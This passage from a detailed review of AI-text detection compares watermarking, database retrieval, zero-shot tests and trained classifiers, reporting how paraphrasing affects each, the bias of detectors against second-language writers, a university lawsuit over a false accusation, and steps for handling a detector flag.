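The first row counts tokens and the others count whole texts, so the comparison isn't exact, but that can't explain such large differences. The specialists failed mainly because a human text was misclassified if any one of them flagged it. If 21 independent detectors each wrongly flagged 4.4% of human texts, together they would flag 61%. Each specialist also had a harder task than the general detector, because it had to distinguish its own model's text from both human writing and the text of 20 similar models.

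A broad training set is therefore better than a collection of narrow ones. However, the 99.6% accuracy is weak evidence of performance on text from new models, because the test texts came from the same 21 models and ten collections as the training texts. Gromadzki and colleagues warn that accuracy could be lower on unfamiliar or heavily paraphrased text.

Rivera Soto and colleagues measured the drop better. They tested a classifier built on Longformer, a model for long documents, using only false positive rates up to 1%. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect classifier scores 100, it scored 81 on MAGE, the benchmark it was trained on, and 58 on M4, a different benchmark. If they used the standard scaling, its average detection rate over that range was about 62% on MAGE and 16% on M4.

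The same problem arises with languages. When Ozaman ran English-trained detectors on Kazakh text, almost all the texts they flagged as machine-written were by humans. GPTZero responded to this problem by collecting nearly as much text in other languages as in English. Adam and colleagues tested it on 2,200 texts in 24 languages and measured a detection rate of 97.6%, with a false positive rate close to zero. Their figures for Originality.ai's multilingual version imply that it flagged about 15% of the human texts.

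Retraining keeps a detector current, but it also changes the scores of human texts, so an unchanged essay may pass in March and fail in June. The builders have to reset the threshold after every update, and anyone who keeps a score as evidence should record the version that produced it. The human examples also become dated. Builders leave out text written after 2021 or 2022 to avoid labelling machine text as human, so the classifier isn't trained on the writing of people who have read chatbots' prose for years.

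### Recognising a style from a few examples

Another way to handle a new model is to train a network on writing style in general, then use it to compare a suspect text with a few samples from the model. Rivera Soto and colleagues build on a 2024 study by some of the same researchers, which showed that networks trained to judge whether one person wrote two texts can also recognise a language model from as few as five samples.

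That earlier method needed training texts with known authors. The newer one replaces them with a reconstruction exercise:

1. A language model paraphrases a human post from Reddit, which keeps the meaning and changes the wording.
2. One network converts the original post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers keep this network fixed.
3. A second network, the style encoder, converts the original into another list of numbers.
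4. A third network tries to rebuild the original from the paraphrase and both lists.

Because the paraphrase and the first list already supply the content, the style encoder can reduce the error only by capturing what the paraphrase changed, such as punctuation, syntax and word choice.

To detect a model's text, the software computes the style vectors $e(x_1), \dots, e(x_k)$ of $k$ samples from that model, averages them, and measures how closely the suspect text $x$ points in the same direction:

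$$\text{score}(x) = \cos\left(e(x),\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e(x_i)\right)$$

The table gives results on M4, using the same scale from 50 to 100 for false positive rates up to 1%. None of the models or genres in the test appeared in the style encoder's training data.

| Representation | One sample | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| New style encoder | 69 | 96 |
| Best earlier style encoders | 61 | 89 |
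| Vectors that represent meaning | 52 | 62 |

On the standard scaling, 96 corresponds to an average detection rate of about 92%, and 69 to about 38%. Binoculars also scored 69, and it used no samples. Meaning vectors did poorly, which suggests that the method responds to style rather than to a shared subject.

When the checker doesn't know which model may have written a text, the software can compare it with samples from several models and keep the highest similarity. With five samples from each model, this method scored 93. When the samples included paraphrased machine text, the score stayed above 90 even after a paraphrasing model had altered most of the texts.

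A version that needs no samples from the suspected model is closer to an ordinary classifier. It is trained on MAGE to place machine texts near a single point, assuming that people's styles vary more than models' do, and it treats texts far from that point as human. On models absent from training, its AUROC was 97%, compared with 93% for the Longformer classifier. On unfamiliar genres, it scored 91% and the Longformer 95%. Style seems to generalize better to new models than to new genres.

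A teacher could apply the sample-based method by asking a chatbot for five answers to the assignment, but would still need many human answers to set a threshold. The style encoder was also trained only on English Reddit posts of 32 to 128 tokens, which are very different from a 2,000-word essay. A student who has the chatbot imitate their own writing, as in Epoch AI's test, changes the features that the method compares.

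### What the probability means

A classifier's output of 0.97 means, at best, that 97% of the texts with this score are machine-written in a collection like the training set, where usually about half the examples are machine-written. If only one in 100 submissions is machine-written, the odds of 97 to 3 shrink by a factor of 99, and the chance that a machine wrote a text with this score is about 25%, not 97%.

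The same detector score can be strong evidence in one genre and weak evidence in another. In the Chicago study, Originality.ai scored almost every excerpt that Claude Opus 4 had written for the novel category higher than the human excerpts, with an AUROC of 0.9999. But the average scores of the two groups differed by only 0.42, so many of the machine excerpts scored below 0.5. Jabarian and Imas calculated the threshold that best separated human from machine text in each genre. For Originality.ai, it ranged from 0.003 for novels to 0.72 for résumés. For Pangram, it ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.00 for novels.

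A percentage can also be ambiguous. Adam and colleagues point out that "50% AI" may mean that the detector is certain a machine wrote half the text, or that it is undecided about the whole text. GPTZero's separate class for mixed documents is meant to distinguish these cases. Turnitin's percentage estimates how much of the document is AI writing, so a low figure may still reflect high confidence about one paragraph.

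A classifier's score is hard to explain to an accused student because the classifier combines many thousands of numbers, most of which don't correspond to anything a person could name. By contrast, someone with the key can repeat a watermark calculation, and a database search can produce the matching text.

GPTZero's Deep Scan feature tries to show which sentences mattered. One of the techniques behind it, occlusion, removes a sentence $s_k$ from the document $d$ and measures the change in the output:

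$$\delta_k = P(\text{AI} \mid d) - P(\text{AI} \mid d \text{ without } s_k)$$

In a test on 100 documents, removing the sentences that Deep Scan ranked highest lowered the AI probability. This confirms that those sentences influenced the detector, but not that they are machine-like. A student who asks what is wrong with a highlighted sentence learns only that removing it would lower the score.

Research on more interpretable detectors hasn't solved this problem. In *AEyeDE*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) run a text through a language model and record how much attention the model gives to each earlier token as it processes the next. They found small patterns in these records that occur at different rates in human and machine text. The patterns may help researchers understand a detector, but a disciplinary panel could not reasonably ask a student to explain them. Emi and Spero strongly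 discourage using Pangram as the only evidence in an academic misconduct case.

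## The methods compared on the same texts

Detection rates for different methods are hard to compare because they are usually measured on texts of different lengths, from different models, and at different false positive rates. Few studies have tested two or more of the four methods on the same texts, partly because the usual test collections limit which methods can be compared. RAID, the 2024 benchmark, consists of finished texts without a watermark or a provider's log, so researchers can use it to evaluate only zero-shot tests and trained classifiers.

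PAN, a competition that tests research teams' software on common data, also tests the methods separately. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), one task is to recognise machine writing. In another, teams add a watermark to an existing text and try to detect it after unknown software has altered the text. The watermarking task also covers human writing, so its results won't show how a watermark added during generation compares with a classifier.

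Stowe and Patil (2026) found in *Spotlights and Blindspots* that choices of method that researchers often overlook strongly affect how well a detector appears to perform. One example is the choice of sampling settings, which Fraser and colleagues list among the factors that make text easier or harder to detect. A lower temperature helps the zero-shot test Fast-DetectGPT but weakens Aaronson's watermark. In a report of 100 weather words written at temperature 1, the watermark's total score averages 6.9 standard deviations above chance. At temperature 0.5 the model has less choice, and the figure falls to 4.6, while the average Fast-DetectGPT score rises from 0 to 3.8, further from the human average.

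### All four methods on paraphrased answers

Krishna and colleagues made the first comparison of all four methods in their 2023 experiment on retrieval. Using the same answers, each about 300 tokens long, and a 1% false positive rate, they tested retrieval, a green-list watermark, DetectGPT and the classifier that OpenAI later withdrew. The table gives detection rates before and after the paraphrasing model DIPPER heavily reworded the answers. The retrieval method used BM25 to search a database of 3,000 answers from the same model.

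| Model and text | Watermark | Retrieval | DetectGPT | OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, original | 100% | 100% | 74.9% | 59.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, paraphrased | 55.8% | 97.8% | 7.6% | 32.7% |
| OPT-13B, original | 100% | 100% | 29.8% | 33.5% |
| OPT-13B, paraphrased | 51.4% | 97.3% | 1.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT-3.5, original | Not tested | 100% | 1.0% | 40.5% |
| GPT-3.5, paraphrased | Not tested | 96.2% | 0% | 38.1% |

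In a second task, the models continued Wikipedia passages. DetectGPT's detection rate for GPT-2 XL fell from 70.3% to 4.6%, which is the paper's best-known result. The watermark's rate fell from 100% to 57.2%, and the rate for the 2023 version of GPTZero fell from 13.9% to 1.2%.

Paraphrasing weakened the zero-shot test most, cutting its detections of GPT-2 XL's answers by about 90%. It cut the classifier's detections by 45% on those answers but only 6% on GPT-3.5's. The classifier had missed most of the GPT-3.5 answers even before paraphrasing, so this stability was of little use.

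The paraphrases mostly kept the original meaning, at least by an automatic measure. Depending on the model and task, 88–99% of them were closer in meaning to the original than two human versions of the same paragraph typically are to each other.

The comparison gave retrieval one advantage, a tiny database that contained the original of every paraphrase. In the test described earlier, with a database of 15 million entries, the same method found 80.4% of Wikipedia paraphrases. That is still far higher than the watermark's 57.2% on Wikipedia continuations, although the two figures come from different texts and models.

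The classifier results are out of date, because neither OpenAI's classifier nor that version of GPTZero is still in use. The experiment is better evidence about the watermark and retrieval, because it shows how paraphrasing affects each.

### Repeated rewording

Sadasivan and colleagues also tested all four methods, using news passages of about 300 tokens. They used different source models and paraphrasers for different methods, so their results show how much paraphrasing can weaken each method but can't be used to rank the methods.

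| Method | Measure | Original text | After one rewording | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | Detection rate at 1% false positives | 99.8% | 54.6–80.7% | Below 20% |
| Retrieval | Accuracy | 100% | Nearly 100% | Below 60% |
| DetectGPT | AUROC | 0.965 | 0.598 | Not reported |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier | Detection rate at 1% false positives | 100% | About 92% | Not reported |

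The test of retrieval used equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

The classifier's small loss is less impressive because the classifier was tested against a much smaller paraphrasing model than the watermark and retrieval were. Sadasivan and colleagues also suspect that trained detectors did well because their training data included human texts like those in the test.

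An attacker who could see a detector's scores lowered its detection rate more. The watermark's rate fell to 4.0% in one test, and the classifier's to 80%.

Human ratings offer some evidence on whether retrieval failed because paraphrasing had changed the meaning. Raters judged that 70% of DIPPER's paraphrases preserved the content well after one round and 61% after five. With a second paraphrasing model, the figures were 92% and 80%. A language model also answered 97% of questions correctly from the original passages and at least 95.5% from the paraphrases. Repeated paraphrasing therefore changed some content in a sizeable minority of texts but left most of the facts intact. The raters saw text from a different model than the one used to test retrieval, so we can't tell from their ratings how many of the retrieval failures involved a change of meaning.

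### The European Commission's study

The European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026), published on 8 May, cover text, audio, and images and video. The Commission ordered the studies as input for its Code of Practice. Puccetti wrote the study on text, and its ratings are his own judgement rather than the Commission's.

He rates five approaches against the requirements of the AI Act. The table converts his verbal ratings to a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) for the three that correspond to the methods compared here. He treats zero-shot tests and trained classifiers as one approach.

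| Requirement | What he rates | Watermarking | Retrieval | Zero-shot tests and classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Correct results on ordinary text | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Effectiveness | Results on short text | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Robustness | Strength of the evidence that it works | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Robustness | Resistance to editing | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Reliability | Results across subjects and styles | 3 | 4 | 3 |
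| Reliability | Difficulty for outsiders of learning the signal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Accessibility | How well an interface can explain the result to all users | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Interoperability | Use across different providers | 3 | 2 | 4 |

"Accessibility" here follows the EU's accessibility law for products and services. It concerns whether everyone, including people with disabilities, could use and understand an interface, not whether a provider lets the public use its detector. Retrieval scores low on interoperability because providers would need to share their stored texts and agree on a search method.

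The other two approaches are structural marking, which alters a model's weights, and signed metadata attached to a file. Metadata scores 5 for effectiveness but 1 for resistance to editing, because any change to the text invalidates the signature, and copying the text into another document can leave the metadata behind. Puccetti concludes that no approach meets all the requirements.

Only the watermark ratings come with new measurements. Puccetti tested six schemes on text from two open models at a 1% false positive rate. The schemes detected 96–100% of 200-token texts and 83–96% of 50-token texts. After software replaced half the words in a text with synonyms, the detection rate ranged from 48% to 99.5%. The six do not include the schemes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use. The detection rate for OpenAI's textGrain fell to 17% after a quarter of the words changed. A single rating for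 watermarking therefore leaves out most of what a checker needs to know, because detection depends on the scheme, the length of the text and how much it has been edited.

The combined rating for zero-shot tests and classifiers is even less informative. On Puccetti's illustrative numerical scale, a 3 for effectiveness means detecting 90–95% of 200-token machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. DetectGPT fell far below that rate on all three models Krishna and colleagues tested, while in Epoch AI's 2026 test Pangram caught every machine text written from a plain request and flagged no human texts.

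Puccetti gives more weight to experiments than to theory when he rates the strength of the evidence. His example is *Watermarks in the Sand*, whose proof implies that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark. He cites a 2025 study by Harel-Canada and colleagues which found that watermarks can withstand that attack in practice. This finding doesn't contradict the success of simpler paraphrasing, which the proof doesn't rely on.

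### Watermarks against other detectors on short answers

Puccetti rates watermarking above detection from the text alone, but the ranking can reverse on short answers. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) compared the first 100 tokens of answers to 5,233 prompts by Gemma-7B, an open Google model, with human answers to the same prompts. Model answers are harder to distinguish from these than from unrelated human text.

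Bahri and Wieting, both at Google DeepMind, set the thresholds on a separate collection of questions. Their main measure is accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine texts. The detectors in each row scored the same texts:

| Watermark in the text | Watermark check | Binoculars | Average log-probability | RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's scheme | 90.4% | 93.1% | 91.7% | 86.0% |
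| Green list, strong ($\delta = 3$) | 90.2% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 82.2% |
| Green list, medium ($\delta = 2$) | 80.6% | 92.9% | 91.7% | 85.1% |
| Green list, weak ($\delta = 0.5$) | 58.0% | 93.4% | 91.5% | 85.9% |

Binoculars beat the watermark check in every row, although it used two Falcon models and no information about Gemma or the key. A watermark is hard to detect in a hundred tokens from a model trained to follow instructions, because such a model often has few likely choices for the next token. The log-probability test had an advantage because it scored the text with Gemma itself, which outsiders often can't do. The classifier also had an advantage because it was trained on Gemma's answers to other questions.

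These figures are a poor guide for deciding whether to accuse someone of using a language model. Accuracy here is the average of the share of machine texts detected and the share of human texts correctly passed, so a detector with 93.1% accuracy could wrongly flag 1% of human texts or 10%.

A stronger watermark made the other detectors slightly worse. As $\delta$ rose from 0.5 to 3, the RoBERTa classifier's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 82.2%, probably because the green list made Gemma's wording less like the unmarked text the classifier was trained on.

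### When either method can flag a text

Puccetti suggests using several approaches in turn: if a text has no metadata and no watermark, a checker can fall back on other detectors. If either of two methods can flag a text, and their errors are independent, the combined false positive rate and detection rate are

$$f = f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2, \qquad d = 1 - (1-d_1)(1-d_2).$$

If a text is flagged whenever either of two methods flags it, and each method has a 1% false positive rate, together they wrongly flag 1.99% of human texts, provided their errors are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a watermark and a classifier, because a person's style doesn't affect whether their words happen to match a secret key. Two classifiers are more likely to flag the same human texts, which lowers the combined rate. For any two methods, the combined rate is at most the sum of the separate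 rates.

To keep the total at 1%, the checker has to divide that allowance between the methods. Suppose the watermark check has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 89%, the result for SynthID-Text on 200-token answers in the Meta team's test. A classifier then checks the texts that weren't flagged, with a false positive rate of 0.9% and a detection rate of 80%. If 100 of 10,000 texts are machine-written, all by the watermarked model, the results are:

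| Step | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark check | 89 | 10 | 90% |
| Classifier, on the remaining texts | 9 | 89 | 9% |
| Both steps | 98 | 99 | 50% |

Checking for a watermark first and then running the classifier on the remaining texts catches nearly every machine text, but most of the classifier's flags are wrong because the watermark check has already removed most of the machine texts. The classifier is more useful when some of the machine texts come from models without the watermark. If half do, about a third of its flags are right. A report on a flagged text should state which method flagged it, because a watermark match is much stronger evidence than a classifier flag.

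Requiring both methods to agree lowers the false positive rate in this example to about one in 110,000, but it also lowers the detection rate to 71%. Under this rule, anyone who removes the watermark escapes detection, however good the classifier is.

The same arithmetic applies to checks with many providers. Puccetti proposes a central service that would send a text to every participating company's detector. With ten companies, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% to keep the combined rate near 1%.

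### How much combining detectors helped

Bahri and Wieting measured the benefit of combining a watermark check with a second detector on their 100-token answers. Their simplest rule flags a text if its watermark score is high enough, and otherwise lets the second detector decide. With Aaronson's watermark and Binoculars, the rule was 94.8% accurate, compared with 93.1% for Binoculars alone. Adding RADAR, a weaker classifier, instead lowered accuracy to 85.4%, five points below the watermark check alone.

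Logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each score, worked better:

| Detector combined with Aaronson's watermark | Accuracy alone | Simple rule | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.1% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| Average log-probability | 91.7% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 86.0% | 94.7% | 98.3% |
| RADAR | 72.9% | 85.4% | 91.5% |

The RoBERTa classifier was less accurate than Binoculars on its own but more useful when combined with a watermark check. Log-probability and the watermark both worked less well on prompts that left the model little choice of words, while the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. On the 20% of prompts that left the least choice, adding the classifier to a watermark check raised accuracy from 75% to over 95%. The gain could be smaller if the classifier hasn't been trained on text from the model being detected.

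Combining also helped at low false positive rates. On a measure restricted to rates up to 1%, a variant of the simple rule improved on log-probability by 17% and on Binoculars by 14%. Bahri and Wieting caution that this measure somewhat favors methods with more thresholds to adjust.

Running the watermark check first also saves computing time, because the check usually needs no language model. With most of the watermarks tested, it classified roughly 20–40% of the cases, so the slower detector had to score only the rest.

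Combining the watermark check with another detector helped little after Gemini 1.5 Pro paraphrased the answers. The watermark check did little better than guessing, and the other detectors had accuracies of around 70–80%. However, the learned combination with the RoBERTa classifier still gained 8% with Aaronson's scheme. Krishna and colleagues' results suggest that a database search would complement a watermark better on paraphrased text, but Bahri and Wieting didn't test one.

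### The results side by side

Figures in the same row of the table come from the same test, and a dash means the test didn't include the method. The rows use different texts and measures, so figures can't be compared between rows. Perrone and Romano tested English text from four open models, and Epoch AI tested text from three 2026 models. None of these tests included the watermarks now used for Claude and ChatGPT.

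| Test | Measure | Watermark | Retrieval | Zero-shot test | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, GPT-2 XL, original | Detection rate at 1% false positives | 100% | 100% | 74.9% (DetectGPT) | 59.2% (OpenAI) |
| The same answers, paraphrased | Detection rate at 1% false positives | 55.8% | 97.8% | 7.6% (DetectGPT) | 32.7% (OpenAI) |
| Bahri and Wieting, Gemma-7B, original | Accuracy | 90.4% (Aaronson) | — | 93.1% (Binoculars) | 86.0% (RoBERTa) |
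| The same answers, paraphrased | Accuracy | About 50% | — | About 70–80% | About 70–80% |
| Perrone and Romano, machine text | Detection rate at 1% false positives | — | — | 93.5% (Binoculars) | 66.8% (RADAR) |
| Epoch AI, plain requests | Detection rate, with 0 of 495 human passages flagged | — | — | — | 100% (Pangram) |

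## Judging edited, mixed and second-language writing

Most of the tests so far compared text written entirely by a model with text written without one. Many real documents fall in between. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the model to change the user's own text.

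### Four hard cases

The table shows what each method would probably report about four such documents.

| Document | Watermark | Retrieval | Zero-shot test | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human essay, proofread by a model | Little or nothing | Match, if the model returned the whole essay | Close to the original's score | Often human, but some detectors flag it |
| Human text, translated by a model | Full watermark | Match | Uncertain | Probably machine |
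| Model's draft, heavily rewritten by a person | Weak or nothing | Match, if enough of the wording or content survives | Closer to human | Lower score than the draft |
| Report with one machine-written section | Clear only if the checker tests that section alone | Match for that section | Clear only if the checker scores that section alone | Clear if the detector scores passages separately |

Anthropic warns that when a model proofreads an essay, its few corrections may be too little text for the watermark to be detected. Suppose a model with Aaronson's watermark changes 30 words in a 1,000-token essay, and has as much choice in each change as it had for the word in the weather report. The essay's total score would average only 0.65 standard deviations above chance.

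But the evidence grows with length. At the same rate of correction, a 20,000-token dissertation would score on average 2.9 standard deviations above chance, enough to pass a 1% threshold. This is consistent with Anthropic's help page, which warns that text can carry the watermark even if Claude only proofread it.

A search of a database of model outputs can match a person's essay that the model has proofread. Spelling mistakes are statistically improbable, so removing them moves a zero-shot score toward machine writing, but only slightly. Thai and colleagues cite research in which ordinary detectors often flagged human text that a model had polished.

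When a watermarked model translates a person's writing, the translation carries a full watermark even though the person supplied every idea. Axios points out that a company could put an AI signature on its own press release by having it translated. A search of the model provider's logs would also find the translation, but the EU Code limits those logs to outputs, so the writer would have to produce the original. A zero-shot test may miss the translation because it scores the wording without the source text that made it predictable. In the closest measurement, by Nakajima and Mizuno, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars missed most of the abstracts that models had rewritten.

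A watermark weakens quickly when a person rewrites a model's draft. Anthropic expects it to survive light editing but not having every word replaced. If the person replaces half the tokens at random and each score depends on four tokens, about 6% of the scores stay intact. Retrieval is probably the best of the four methods for such text, though Krishna and colleagues tested it on rewording by a model, not by people. Even if all four methods miss the text, the model may have supplied the argument and its order.

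When one section of a long report is machine-written, the human-written sections dilute the evidence. A detector can avoid this by checking each section separately, with a threshold suited to the section's length. Checking ten sections gives ten chances of a false positive, so each check needs a false positive rate of about 0.1% to keep the rate for the whole report near 1%.

### What a watermark proves about edited text

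Because a watermark can't distinguish writing from heavy editing, what a match proves about misconduct depends on the rules.

If a course bans language models altogether, a strong match is good evidence of a breach. If it allows translation, the same match doesn't show whether the student broke the rules. If it allows only proofreading, a few corrected commas are unlikely to explain a strong match in a 1,000-word essay, so the teacher has good reason to ask what else the model did.

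Anthropic notes that people can excerpt marked text or combine it with other material. A match in a group report doesn't show which student used Claude.

### Detectors that grade or locate editing

Thai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mixed text. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, a detector can look for the boundary. If a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, each sentence combines the person's idea with the model's wording, so there is no boundary to find.

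EditLens, a detector designed for paraphrased and polished text, estimates how much a language model has changed a text. To train it, its developers had language models edit human texts, using a collection of 303 instructions, and measured how far each result had moved from its source. One measure was the cosine distance between vectors representing the two texts' meanings. A model with 24 billion parameters then learned to predict this distance from the edited text alone. The score therefore describes the size of the change, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that a model wrote 40% of the words.

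EditLens classified texts as human-written, AI-edited or fully AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy. GPTZero reached 74.7%, Pangram's ordinary classifier 73.0% and Binoculars 48.5%. EditLens had the advantage of being trained on texts from the same sources as the test texts, and three of its four authors are affiliated with Pangram. Its average F1 fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on email, which was absent from its training data.

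The scores rise with the amount of AI editing. Among nine standard edits in the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" received the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" received the highest. When human experts edited a model's answers, the score fell in 88.9% of cases.

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, estimate two things for each word: the chance that a model edited it, and the size of the change if it did. Averaging over the text gives the editing scope $Q$, the intensity $M$ and the overall magnitude

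$$S = QM.$$

If a model lightly changed 60% of the words, with an intensity of 0.2, $S$ is 0.12. $S$ is also 0.12 if the model heavily changed 15% of the words, with an intensity of 0.8, so a single score for the text would not distinguish the two cases.

MixDetect's AUROC for finding edited words was 0.885. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, it would find about 26% of edited words while wrongly marking 1% of the others, so a highlighted word is weak evidence. But the detector distinguished a model's editing from a person's. In 86 sets of essays, the average score was about 0.011 both before and after a person's revision, and 0.594 after a model's. This could matter to a student who had help from a tutor, though MixDetect's creators warn against using it alone to establish misconduct.

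Commercial detectors have moved the same way. According to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*, Pangram 3.0 sorts text into four grades, from fully human to fully generated, and analyzes each segment of a long document separately. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) describes a research detector that distinguishes a text's creator from its editor. It looks for signs of the creator in how the argument fits together and signs of the editor in the style of short units of text.

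Editing is hard to detect partly because it leaves different signs from full generation, not just fainter ones. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 45,000 human and generated texts with 273,420 edited ones. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and used its words more evenly. Edited text had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than its source and used its words less evenly. A detector trained only on fully generated text may therefore rely on the wrong signs.

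### Second-language writers

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. In the published version, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 (98%) were flagged by at least one detector. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) mistakenly gives 98% as the rate for a single detector.

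Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to low perplexity. Writers with a limited vocabulary tend to choose common words, which a scoring model predicts easily. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices more like a native speaker's, and the detectors' average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

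Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, but chance alone can't explain a gap between 61% and 5%. A more serious objection is that the writers also differed in age, subject and purpose. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) raise this problem with comparisons between groups of writers. The vocabulary experiment partly addresses it by comparing versions of the same essays, but it also introduced ChatGPT's wording. Most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, so the 61.3% figure is a poor estimate for current products.

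Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same English essays. They also compared essays by learners of Czech with essays by Czech schoolchildren, using Plagramme and two classifiers they had trained.

| Test | Detector | Second-language essays flagged | Native essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, English | Average of seven | 61.3% | 5.1% |
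| Al Ali and colleagues, the same English essays | Plagramme | 23.1% | 0% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Czech | Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Czech | Word-frequency classifier | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Czech | Fine-tuned language model | 32.6% | 37.7% |

The gap in English was smaller but still large enough to rule out using Plagramme on such essays. Its scores on the English essays were almost unrelated to predictability, so low perplexity doesn't explain the remaining gap. In Czech, the learners' essays were less predictable than the schoolchildren's, probably because learners make many mistakes with the language's complicated word endings. The detector in the last row did equally badly on both groups.

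Two other results suggest that a detector can avoid a large gap, at least on long texts or a familiar task. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites Turnitin's own finding that the gap was significant only in texts below its 300-word minimum. Yang Jiang, a researcher at the testing company ETS, reports accuracy close to 100% for detectors built specifically for GRE essays, which leaves little room for a large gap unless second-language writers made up a small share of the sample. However, Geng and Poibeau cite a 2025 study in which every detector tested was highly sensitive to the writer's language level.

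Park and colleagues avoided comparing different writers. They took 104,752 documents by second-language writers from 2018–2022 and compared each with the version that a native-speaking editor had corrected:

| Detector | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE (a trained classifier) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
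| RoBERTa classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |

More native-sounding English therefore made false flags less likely with MAGE and more likely with Fast-DetectGPT. The false-positive rates are less informative than this contrast, because Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's score and used a threshold of 0.5. Simple statistics such as average log-probability flagged nearly every document, probably more because of the threshold than the writing. The study also included no machine texts, so Binoculars, which flagged almost nothing, might also be poor at detecting them.

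Other groups may face a similar problem. Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector on Reddit posts cut to 300 words. It flagged 1.7% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.2% of those from general forums. They couldn't confirm who was autistic, and the detector is obsolete, so the result is mainly a reason to test current products.

Watermarks don't share this bias, because a person's style doesn't affect how often their writing matches a secret key by chance. But second-language writers may use models more often for translation and polishing, so detectors may correctly find watermarks in more of their work, even when the rules allow that help. Chambers and Kelley report that OpenAI gave the risk of stigmatising such writers as a reason for not releasing a watermark earlier.

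Retrieval may be biased against second-language writers if they use more conventional wording or have models correct more of their essays, since both make false matches more likely. Measuring the effect of conventional wording would require checking second-language essays against a provider's real database.

### A wrongful accusation

Adelphi University, in New York, accused Orion Newby, a first-year student, of using AI to write a history essay that it considered "too advanced". Newsday reported that, according to the lawsuit, a Turnitin result was one factor in the decision. Newby has learning and neurological disabilities, and said that they and the tutoring he receives for them had influenced his style. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that a second offence could have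 led to expulsion.

On 28 January 2026 a state judge called Adelphi University's finding against Newby and the denial of his appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason", according to Newsday. The court annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record. The law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* explains that Adelphi hadn't substantially followed its own procedures, and that the same administrator handled both the case and the appeal. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that American courts have historically been reluctant to overturn such decisions.

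The case doesn't show how often such errors happen. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers said so. These are the teenagers' own accounts, so some of the accusations may have been correct.

### What to do after a flag

These steps address the errors described above:

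1. **Check the length.** Treat a flag on a text below the detector's minimum, such as Turnitin's 300 words, as no result.
2. **Establish what the rules allowed.** If students could use a model for translation or proofreading, ask about that first.
3. **Use a second, independent method.** An educational organisation can apply for access to Claude's watermark detector. A second classifier is weaker confirmation, because similar detectors make similar mistakes: all seven in Liang and colleagues' test flagged the same 18 human essays.
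4. **Look at drafts, notes and version history.** A document that grew over several days supports the writer. A missing history proves little, because people write in different programs, and a dishonest student can retype a chatbot's answer.
5. **Talk to the writer.** Share the flagged passages and ask about the argument, the sources and any help. Allow for nerves, disability and tutoring.
6. **Separate the roles.** Someone other than the accuser should decide the case, and another person should hear any appeal.
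7. **Impose no penalty on a score alone.** If the other steps produce no evidence, close the case.

Liebert Cassidy Whitmore notes that private schools in California must give an accused student notice of the charges and a chance to respond.

### Whether to use detectors in discipline at all

Liang and colleagues strongly caution against using detectors in education, particularly on second-language writing. Geng and Poibeau argue that even a fairly accurate detector carries significant risks when institutions use it for discipline, and they suggest encouraging people to disclose how they used a model. Jonathan Bailey, a plagiarism consultant, called detectors "black boxes" in The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*. Unlike a plagiarism report, a detector's score comes with no comparable evidence that a person can check.

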